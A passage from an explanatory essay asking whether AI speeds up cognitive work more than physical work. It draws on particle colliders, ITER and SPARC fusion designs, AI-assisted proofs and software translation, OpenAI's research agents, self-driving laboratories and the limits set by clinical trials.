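The Superconducting Super Collider would have been an 83-kilometre ring in Texas with about three times the LHC's energy. When Congress cancelled it in 1993, crews had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel and the project had spent about $2 billion. Its expected total cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion.

CERN's member states approved the LHC 14 months later. It met similar resistance, and CERN shed about 800 permanent staff during construction to help pay for it. Canelli argues that the two projects differed mainly in their backers' willingness to finish them. That is probably part of the explanation, but the LHC also had a large cost advantage because CERN put it in a tunnel it had already dug for an earlier collider.

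The LHC took 15 years from approval to regular operation, even though CERN had to dig only new caverns for the detectors and not a new main tunnel. That time included more than a year of repairs after an electrical fault damaged its magnets in 2008. The project also needed detectors, cooling equipment, steady funding and more than a thousand large superconducting magnets, so robots that only dug tunnels would have done little to bring the LHC's opening forward.

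A slow project gives politicians more opportunities to cancel it. If a collider had, for illustration, a 3% chance of losing its funding each year, it would have a 67% chance of surviving thirteen years of construction and a 96% chance of surviving 1.3 years. Besides saving time, faster construction by robots may therefore reduce the risk that a project is cancelled after it starts, although it cannot secure a government's initial approval.

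In China the delay has come before construction. Chinese physicists published a design for a 100-kilometre collider in 2023, but Swissinfo reported that the country has since shelved the plan and deferred a decision until 2030. Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN until January 2026, said that the Chinese machine would have had a good chance of starting before the FCC if the government had approved it now. China builds large projects such as nuclear reactors quickly, but that speed won't help the collider unless someone agrees to fund it.

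### Designs that make a collider smaller

A better design can shorten construction by reducing how much has to be built. In a proton collider, magnets bend the beam round the ring, and the maximum energy is roughly proportional to the magnetic field times the size of the ring. If the field is doubled, a ring half as long can reach the same energy. The LHC's magnets have a field of 8.3 tesla. With 20-tesla magnets, the same tunnel could reach 33 trillion electronvolts instead of 14.

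Short superconducting magnets of the right type have reached only 2 to 4 tesla so far, and Arduini and colleagues expect a full-length 20-tesla version to take 25 years to develop. Stronger magnets would not help the FCC's first stage, because it collides electrons, which radiate more energy when they turn more sharply and so need a large ring at these energies.

Muons might avoid this problem. They are about 200 times heavier than electrons and lose far less energy on a curve. A muon is also a single particle, while a proton divides its energy among many smaller parts, so physicists could use muons to study the same physics at a much lower total energy. One design for CERN has an 11-kilometre collider ring and is meant to have a reach close to that of the 91-kilometre proton machine. It would use existing tunnels to accelerate the muons, although nobody has yet shown that the equipment would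 fit.

A muon collider could save far more digging than the FCC's engineers have saved since 2018. But muons at rest last only about two millionths of a second, and engineers have to gather them into a narrow beam and accelerate them before they decay. The research would take at least ten years, CHF 300 million and 1,800 person-years for the accelerator alone, and it includes building a machine to demonstrate the method. Jones expects even a superintelligence to speed up particle physics only modestly. The muon collider is the best reason to think he may be too pessimistic, since a smaller machine could reduce the amount of equipment the field needs, although physicists would still have to build a test machine to find out whether the design works.

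### ITER and SPARC

Fusion is a more advanced example of the same idea. ITER, in the south of France, and SPARC, in Massachusetts, are both tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that use magnets to confine a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. The aim is to make hydrogen nuclei fuse and release more energy than outside heating supplies to the plasma.

The pressure of the plasma pushes outwards, and the magnetic field holds it in. A field of strength B exerts a pressure proportional to B², and a tokamak can keep its plasma stable only up to a certain fraction of that pressure, known as β (beta). In the temperature range that tokamaks use, the fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with the square of the plasma pressure. Putting these together gives

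fusion power per unit volume ∝ β² · B⁴

If β stays the same, doubling the field makes each cubic metre of plasma produce sixteen times as much power. A collider's beam energy rises only in direct proportion to the field, so stronger magnets can shrink a fusion machine much more than a collider.

| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field at the centre of the plasma | 5.3 tesla | 12.2 tesla |
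| Distance from the machine's centre to the middle of the plasma ring | 6.2 metres | 1.85 metres |
| Plasma volume | about 830 cubic metres | about 20 cubic metres |
| Planned peak fusion power | 500 megawatts | up to 140 megawatts |

SPARC's magnetic field is 2.3 times as strong as ITER's, so the fourth-power rule would give it about 28 times as much fusion power per cubic metre. The planned ratio is about 12, because SPARC's designers chose a lower β to leave a wider safety margin. SPARC should produce more than a quarter of ITER's fusion power from about a fortieth of the plasma volume.

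The seven partners in ITER, including the European Union, China and the United States, signed their agreement in 2006 and expected the first plasma in 2016. ITER's management presented a schedule in 2024 in which research starts in 2034 and operation with deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily, starts in 2039. The causes of the delay included the pandemic, parts that did not fit together precisely enough, and cracks in cooling pipes. Robots might have done the repairs faster, and more accurate manufacturing could have made some of them unnecessary.

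Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced SPARC in 2018 and aimed to start it in 2025. The machine was about 80% complete in July 2026, and the company plans to start it in 2027. If it does, SPARC will have taken about nine years from announcement to operation, compared with 28 years from ITER's agreement to its planned start of research.

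Differences other than size account for some of those 19 years. ITER divides its manufacturing among seven partners who all want work for their own industries, while a single company runs SPARC. ITER also has the harder task of sustaining fusion for several minutes at a time, whereas SPARC has to sustain it for only about ten seconds. And SPARC's designers could draw on decades of tokamak research, some of it done for ITER. Still, a machine with a fortieth of the plasma needs much smaller parts and buildings, so SPARC's size very likely made a difference too.

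SPARC has not yet produced a plasma. If its plasma loses heat faster than the designers expect, the machine will produce less power than planned, and the case for small fusion machines will be weaker.

The smaller design required a better superconductor as well as an understanding of the physics. Physicists knew about the advantage of strong fields long before 2018, but the superconductors in ITER's magnets stop working in fields as strong as those SPARC's magnets produce. SPARC uses a newer kind, from a family of materials discovered in the 1980s. Manufacturers then needed decades to learn how to make it into long, reliable tape at an affordable price. In 2021 the company and MIT tested a large magnet wound from this tape and reached 20 tesla. An AI in 1990 could have worked out why a machine like SPARC would be better than one like ITER, but the tape needed to build it was not yet for sale.

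## What AI has sped up since 2025

Since 2025, AI systems have produced major results in mathematics and taken over large programming jobs, so we can now observe some of the effects of faster thinking. The gains are very large in some fields that need little besides computers, but hard to find in the economy as a whole. We would expect roughly this pattern if thinking is speeding up more than building, but also if AI mainly speeds up work that is easy to check, or if it has not yet had time to affect slow projects.

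### Famous problems in mathematics

By May 2025, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

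On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Those zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

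The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Nobody could read that much, but the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, using several independent checking programs, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the reason for using several is that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language.

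Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a programmer at Anthropic, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second attempt, about 60 copies of Claude spent a day and a half writing programs, testing ideas against known zeros and reviewing each other's arguments. Two of them developed the key ideas, while 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. The failures in both attempts used only computing time. The second attempt did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

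Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covers an OpenAI model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Although the equations describe physical fluids, the problem is purely mathematical, so wind tunnel experiments could not have solved it.

### Why matrix multiplication needed no laboratory

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The product of two matrices with n rows and n columns each has n² entries. The ordinary method uses n multiplications for each entry, so it needs n³ in total.

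In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same trick works on larger n-by-n matrices if each quarter of the matrix takes the place of a single number. Every doubling of n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. Mathematicians call the lowest power that any method can approach ω (omega). It can't be below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, and by 2024 the best known upper bound was about 2.371.

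*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how OpenAI's models tackled the question in two steps. In a paper of 2 October 2026, they reached an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, at which doubling the matrix size n multiplies the work by only about 4.8. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, along with a Lean version of the result that ω is exactly 9/4. If a faster method existed, it could be used repeatedly to shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than the minimum size set by another theorem, so no faster method can exist.

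Neither step depends on a fact about the physical world. A mathematician checks a multiplication method by expanding the algebra and seeing whether it gives the right product for all possible entries, and checks a proof that no faster method exists by following its deductions. Timing programs on a computer would not determine ω, because ω describes how the work grows as n increases without limit. In particle physics, by contrast, several theories can be free of contradictions, and only a measurement shows which one describes nature.

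Outside researchers soon found other proofs of the October result. Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, less than four weeks after OpenAI's paper. But Maier points out that the discovery will not make computers faster in practice, because ω describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become very large, not how fast a program runs on matrices of ordinary size.

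### Software

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner, who created Bun, which Anthropic now owns, estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and many of its crashes came from memory errors that Rust catches automatically. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once at the busiest times. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

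He could check the result unusually well because Bun already had tests containing more than a million individual checks, and they worked whatever language the program was written in. Some copies of Claude wrote code, others looked for faults in it, and the tests showed what was still broken. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Users and developers later found 19 new faults that the tests had missed, and the team fixed them.

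Releasing the new version took longer than writing it. On 8 July, 55 days after the translation was complete, the public could still get it only as a preview, although Anthropic's own coding tool had used it since 17 June. The team spent part of that time on security reviews and further testing. If a human translation would also have needed 55 days afterwards, AI cut the whole job from about 420 days to 66, making it about six times faster, compared with 33 times for the translation alone.

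AI has also made it much faster to prove that software is secure. A formal proof can cover every input of a given kind, whereas a normal test tries only particular inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. The new proofs run to 180 million lines (Tom Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude also translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days (Udinmwen, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, 2026).

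### Slow growth in the wider economy

AI has not yet produced a boom in the wider economy. In a 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith describes recent productivity growth as fairly strong but not amazing.

Large gains in a small part of the economy would be hard to see in national productivity figures. For example, if programming took up 3% of working hours and AI made programmers twice as productive, the economy could produce the same output with 1.5% fewer hours. Spread over three years, that would add about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which is easy to miss because growth already varies from year to year. The mathematical results would add nothing for now. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

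Still, the lack of a boom suggests that a simple division between thinking and building doesn't fully explain where AI speeds up work. Much office work involves no construction, materials or experiments. If AI could dramatically speed up any work that isn't physical, the effect should be spreading well beyond programming and be much easier to see.

### Research inside OpenAI

OpenAI is a good place to look for the limits of AI on cognitive work, because its researchers have the newest models, generous budgets and strong reasons to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different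 tasks to give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

At a 46% success rate, agents would complete a project of five such tasks in a row unaided only about 2% of the time, assuming success on one task did not affect the others. People must find and repair each failure before the next step can begin, so the project's pace still depends on human attention.

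Success also varies by type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. All of these tasks are done on computers, so differences in physical work can't explain the variation.

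People also still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that the researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last.

Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. In October, a typical researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. This measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster they make discoveries. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, warned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures.

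### Friction, diminishing returns and noise

In the same Noahpinion essay, Smith collects several explanations from other writers for why most people live and work much as before, even though he thinks machines smarter than people have arrived.

Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other institutional constraints, or "frictions". The prize for the Riemann hypothesis is a small example. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks, and the computer check took a day, but the Clay Mathematics Institute will wait at least two years after publication before it considers paying the $1 million. Friction probably explains much of the delay in hospitals, banks and government offices. It explains less at OpenAI, where agents need few permits and still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

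François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, suspects that intelligence has diminishing returns. He compares it to the roundness of a ball, which has a maximum. Making a nearly round ball rounder changes little. He grants that machines have other advantages, such as speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of these from ordinary tools. The Riemann proof is evidence against that last point, since mathematicians had computers for decades and did not find a proof. It is less clear evidence against his main idea, because Claude may have succeeded by trying far more approaches than a person could, not by reasoning better about each one. This distinction matters little for the pace of technology, because ordinary thinking in large amounts can be as useful as a little brilliant thinking.

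Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many tasks contain "irreducible error", meaning that the outcome depends partly on chance that no amount of thinking can remove. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. This resembles Amodei's point about chaotic systems. If they are right, some purely cognitive work will hardly speed up. Their argument has little bearing on power stations, though, because engineers already know how to build them and the problem is the time and money it takes.

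Smith accepts that some of these limits may be real, but still expects large gains. People can run as many copies of an AI as they have computers for, and robots could extend this to physical work. AI might also learn the unwritten skills that make some factories better than others. Chinese companies refine rare earth metals cheaply, he argues, because they have spent four decades collecting small tricks. A competitor could put sensors throughout its plant, let AI suggest many small changes, and keep those that work. Finally, AI may find patterns too complicated for people to understand but regular enough to use, as it has with language.

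The factory example is the most relevant to physical technology. It would shorten a kind of learning that has taken decades, without new machines for building things. But the plant still has to run each trial, so the pace depends on how soon the sensors show whether a change helped.

### Cheap checking as a rival explanation

Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, says that mathematics and programming are easy for AI partly because people can verify the results. Being able to verify results may explain the gains of 2026 better than the absence of physical work does.

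The reason is that AI often works by making many attempts and discarding the failures. Let g be the cost of producing an attempt, c the cost of checking it, and p the chance that it succeeds. The expected cost of one success is then

(g + c) / p

If an attempt costs £1,000 to produce and £1,000 to check, and 1% of attempts succeed, each success costs £200,000 on average. If producing attempts were free, each success would still cost £100,000. Checking costs very little in mathematics, so Claude could try 650 ideas that failed. If each had needed a week in a laboratory, testing them one after another would have taken twelve and a half years.

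Better thinking can also raise p by ruling out bad attempts before anyone pays to test them. If it doubled p in the same example, the cost would fall to £50,000. This arithmetic underlies Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to Kelly that an AI that chooses its experiments well can save money and time even where experiments stay expensive.

Physical work is usually hard to check because somebody has to build the thing first, so the two explanations often predict the same thing. Their predictions differ for the work in the top right and bottom left of this table.

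| | Quick to check | Slow or costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly thinking | Formal proofs, translating a well-tested program | Choosing a research direction, forecasting elections |
| Mostly physical | Adjusting a factory process that has good sensors | Colliders, long clinical trials |

The evidence suggests that AI speeds up work more when people can check the results quickly. OpenAI's researchers say that agents lack "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and nobody can check such a judgement quickly. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that when OpenAI and academic partners used coding agents to update old research programs, they found that much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results.

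Automatic checks can also miss much of what makes work useful. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, found that code written by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the project's own tests 38% of the time. That figure overstated how much of the code was ready to use, because code that passed could still be badly documented or hard to maintain. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks in general favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, and that AI does considerably worse on real research inside OpenAI and Google.

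Ease of testing doesn't fully explain the results either. Agents completed only 25% of the tasks involving code for running finished models, even though such code is among the easier things to test. It may have to meet demands that tests capture poorly, or it may just be difficult.

A computer can check that a mathematical proof is correct, but it can't determine what people should learn from it. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of his own proof. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that OpenAI's matrix paper also contained a major result on how large a circuit must be to detect duplicates in a list, a separate question that had been open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had used the result as an intermediate step without announcing it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Now that AI can write proofs faster than people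 can read them, reading may become the bottleneck wherever someone has to understand a result before using it.

There is little evidence so far from the bottom left of the table. If AI rapidly improved factory processes that give quick feedback, while election forecasting and the choice of research directions continued to improve slowly, that would be clear evidence that ease of checking matters more than whether the work is physical.

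### Physical projects have not had time to finish

The lack of spectacular physical results is weak evidence about AI's effect because two years is too short for them to appear. A reactor that takes five years to build, started in January 2026, would open in 2031. If AI halved the construction time, it would open in mid-2028, so in December 2026 it would be under construction either way.

A ten-year project started in January 2025 would be complete by now only if AI had made it more than five times faster. No such project has been completed, which rules out a speed-up of that size across construction but not a twofold one. So far, a smaller speed-up could be visible only in work that people can start and finish within about two years, which includes most software but few power stations.

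Successes also reach the public more easily than failures. AI companies announce the theorems their models prove but rarely list the problems their models failed to solve. The tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems are more informative because the mathematicians reported the failures too, but the models of late 2026 are far stronger.

Some effects on physical projects should be visible before the projects open. Engineers might finish detailed designs sooner, or design errors might force construction crews to redo less work. Laboratory experiments that take days or weeks are even more useful for comparison, because researchers could have run many in sequence since 2025.

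## Automated laboratories and clinical trials

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. This can save time because the laboratory may need fewer experiments, finish each one sooner, or run more of them at once. Clinical trials are harder to speed up, because researchers often have to wait months or years to see whether a treatment worked.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

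*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle of an automated laboratory. The software picks an experiment and translates it into instructions for the machines, which make a sample and measure it. The software then updates its model with the result and picks the next experiment.

Many of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation to pick the next experiment. A statistical model gives every untested recipe x a predicted result, μ(x), and an uncertainty, σ(x). One common rule is to test the recipe with the highest value of

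μ(x) + κ·σ(x)

where a larger κ favours recipes that nobody knows much about. With κ = 1, the software would test a recipe with a predicted yield of 50%, give or take 20, before one with a predicted yield of 60%, give or take 5.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how many experiments are saved by using algorithms to choose them. They divided the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a goal by the number the algorithm needs. The median ratio in published studies was 6. But the reference method is often simple, such as choosing recipes at random, and a good chemist would do better.

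Running experiments in batches saves time by reducing the number of rounds. A campaign's duration is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the time each round takes. A machine that tests 96 recipes at once needs far fewer rounds, but the software has to choose all 96 before it has any of their results.

### The A-Lab and its disputed compounds

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Its robots mix the ingredients, heat them in one of four furnaces and grind the product. They then measure it by X-ray diffraction, which shows how the atoms are arranged. Software trained on published recipes generates the first recipes to try. If none produces a yield above 50%, another algorithm uses the failed attempts to generate better recipes.

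Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, replied that two thirds of the 41 were probably already known. The targets were crystals in which each element has its own fixed positions. In the known versions, different elements share some positions at random, and the two kinds can be hard to tell apart by X-ray diffraction.

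The A-Lab team later explained in an *Author Correction* that "new" meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily to science. The team had also checked the measurements by hand. They confirmed 36 compounds, judged four inconclusive and removed one that had been in the software's training data, which leaves 36 successes out of 57.

The robots tested 353 recipes, or about 21 a day. No human team worked through the same list, so the study doesn't measure a speed-up over people. Most of the benefit probably came from working around the clock with several furnaces, since 30 of the 36 compounds came from the first set of recipes. The second algorithm improved the yield of nine compounds, including six that the first recipes had failed to make. It also skipped recipes whose outcome it could predict from reactions already observed.

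The dispute was about the measuring step. The robots made samples faster than people could determine what was in them. The critics' paper appeared more than three months after the original.

### GPT-5 and a cheaper way to make proteins

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals, DNA and the contents of broken-up cells (lysate). *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to make this cheaper. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston tested them in plastic plates with 384 small wells each. The test protein glows green, so a machine can quickly measure how much each well contains.

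After six rounds in six months, the cost had fallen to $422 per gram of protein. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026) had reported the previous best, $698. Each litre of the new mixture cost about 23% less and produced 27% more protein. The Ginkgo team compared its results with that paper's published figures and did not run the two recipes side by side.

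To achieve this gain, GPT-5 and the robots tested 29,527 mixtures over the six rounds, 24 times as many as the 1,231 that Olsen and colleagues had tested with about 175 hours of laboratory work. Olsen and colleagues had also made a larger improvement, reducing the cost of the chemicals 15-fold, although they started from a worse recipe and so had more room to improve.

People also contributed to the result. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after the team had given GPT-5 internet access and an early version of Olsen and colleagues' paper, and had switched to better DNA and lysate. Nobody can tell how much each change helped. Michael Jewett, who led the earlier work, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). But GPT-5 had suggested one of the most important substitutions in Jewett's recipe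 before it saw the paper.

Analysing data, proposing experiments and waiting for reactions took little more than five days of the six-month project. In each of the six rounds, GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse the data and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The mixtures usually needed 20 hours to react. Much of the remaining time presumably went on preparing and loading chemicals, fixing problems, buying new ingredients and waiting for machines. At busy times, plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours because the laboratory was full. More robots could therefore have shortened the project considerably.

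### Comparisons with chemists

Neither study had people and machines attempt the same task under similar conditions. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, a peer-reviewed paper from 2025, comes closer. The task was to find good conditions for a difficult nickel-catalysed reaction among about 88,000 possible combinations. Chemists designed two plates of experiments, and neither contained conditions that worked. A machine-learning program that chose 96 experiments at a time found conditions that gave a 76% yield.

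The chemists' experiments used the same kind of automated plates, so the advantage came from choosing better experiments rather than from faster robots. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that a better thinker needs fewer tests. However, the result covers only one reaction, and the program still needed experiments to find the answer.

A newer system automates more of the work. In *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a laboratory, now called AutoDNA, in which AI agents design and run DNA experiments from a typed request. According to Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), the version published in Nature in November 2026 matched experts' yields in making DNA and ran several procedures at once 3.2 times faster.

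### How fast the loop can run

How fast a laboratory can run experiments depends heavily on what it studies. A system called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments on light-emitting nanomaterials in 12 hours, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a robot that tested ways of turning stem cells into retinal cells. It needed 111 days to test 143 conditions because the cells took weeks to develop, so PoLARIS ran experiments at almost 200 times the robot's rate.

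Large reported speed-ups are often increases in throughput. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2026), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, cite a chemistry robot that ran 688 experiments in 8 days. At half a day each, the experiments would have taken 344 days by hand, so the robot was 43 times faster. But it handled 16 samples at once, and dividing by 16 leaves a speed-up of 2.7 times. Working 24 hours a day instead of eight could account for the remainder.

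Hebenstreit and colleagues also estimate how much AI could shorten a whole project. Their example is a three-year biomedical project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of waiting for biological processes that nobody can shorten.

| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as now | 36 months | 27.4 months |
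| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 months | 3.6 months |

Laboratory robots matter a great deal once thinking is fast. They save 8.6 months in either row, but in the second row this makes the project more than three times faster. Biological waiting then takes up 3 of the remaining 3.6 months, so better robots would hardly help.

These speed-ups are optimistic. Seven of the eight biomedical researchers the team consulted thought 25-fold was too high for carrying out experiments. The example also counts publication as cognitive work, but papers take an average of 199 days to go from public draft to journal, mostly for institutional reasons. That delay is longer than the whole accelerated project. Researchers can use a result before a journal publishes it, but they may want somebody to check it first.

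Most self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures their builders designed them for. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Building Labs* that the manual engineering needed to adapt one to a new experiment is now the bottleneck. They propose a system that plans the laboratory's layout, simulates it and teaches the robots new skills, starting from an empty room if necessary. New laboratories also take time to build. Ginkgo is building one with 97 robots for the US Department of Energy, and Scientific American reports that it should be running by 2030.

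### From the laboratory to the patient

A new drug has to pass through several stages. In discovery, researchers choose a target in the body, usually a protein, and find a molecule that acts on it. In preclinical work, they test that molecule in cells and animals. Phase I trials then test its safety in a small group of people, Phase II trials check for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it in a larger group.

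The first two durations below are industry benchmarks from *How to improve R&D productivity*, a 2010 study by Paul and colleagues. The others are averages from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report by the trade group BIO.

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 |
| Preclinical work | 1.0 |
| Phase I | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 3.3 |
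| Regulatory review | 1.3 |
| Total | 16.0 |

If AI made discovery instant, a drug would reach patients in 11.5 years instead of 16, about 1.4 times faster. If robots also made preclinical work instant, clinical trials and approval would still take 10.5 years. In *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, Brown and colleagues found a shorter median of 8.3 years from the first human trial to approval, for drugs approved in the United States from 2010 to 2020. With that figure, instant discovery would make the whole process about 1.5 times faster.

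AI has already shortened drug discovery in at least one case. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite Insilico Medicine, which reached a drug candidate for pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, in 18 months instead of the usual five or six years. The company chose the molecule, now called rentosertib, in early 2021. The results of the first trial in patients with the disease appeared in a journal in June 2025, more than four years later, although each patient had taken the drug for only 12 weeks.

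### Waiting for cancers to appear

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows why some results take years. About 106,000 women had a mammogram between April 2021 and December 2022. Radiologists read half of the scans with the help of AI, while two radiologists read each of the others without it. Interim results soon showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

It took much longer to find out whether AI made the screening more accurate. Missed cancers cannot be counted at the time of screening, so the researchers had to wait about two years to see which women developed cancer before their next screening. Gommers and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

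With AI, screening found 338 cancers, and another 82 appeared before the next screening, so it detected 338 of 420, or 80.5%. Without AI, it found 262 and another 93 appeared in the same interval, a detection rate of 73.8%. The difference between 82 and 93 missed cancers may be due to chance, since its random variation is about √(82 + 93), or 13. A trial would need five or six times as many women to establish a difference of this size. Enrolling more women would not have shortened the two-year wait for the next screening, and neither would faster AI or robots.

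Even this result doesn't show whether screening with AI saves lives. It found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared later. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would not have caused harm for many years, if ever. Researchers would have to follow the women for much longer to find out.

### Earlier signs of success

A trial can avoid a long wait by using a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for what patients care about. In HIV, for example, the amount of virus in the blood shows within months whether a treatment works. AI might find more measurements like this.

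But a plausible surrogate can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a sign of a higher risk of death. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported a placebo-controlled trial. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

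American regulators can approve a cancer drug early on the basis of a surrogate, such as shrinking tumours, if the company continues to study the drug. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 such approvals in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024). After more than five years, trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 43% of them. Surrogates get drugs to patients sooner, but often without good evidence that the drugs help. To establish that a new surrogate is reliable, researchers have to compare it with the real outcome, so they must wait for that outcome in at least some trials.

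### Simulated patients and faster recruitment

Simulation can replace some trials if scientists understand the process well enough. In 2018, Badano and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration compared two kinds of breast scan using 2,986 computer-generated patients, and reached the same conclusion as a trial with real women. Their simulation relied on the physics of X-rays, which is well understood. Predicting which women will develop cancer within two years is much harder. Zitnik notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that each biomedical test gives only partial information, so models of disease have relatively little to learn from.

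Recruitment is easier to speed up than observation. A trial has to find suitable patients, and it cannot finish until the last of them has completed the treatment. Suppose recruitment takes 24 months and each patient needs 12 months of observation. Doubling the recruitment rate cuts the trial from 36 months to 24. Even with instant recruitment, the trial would still take 12 months.

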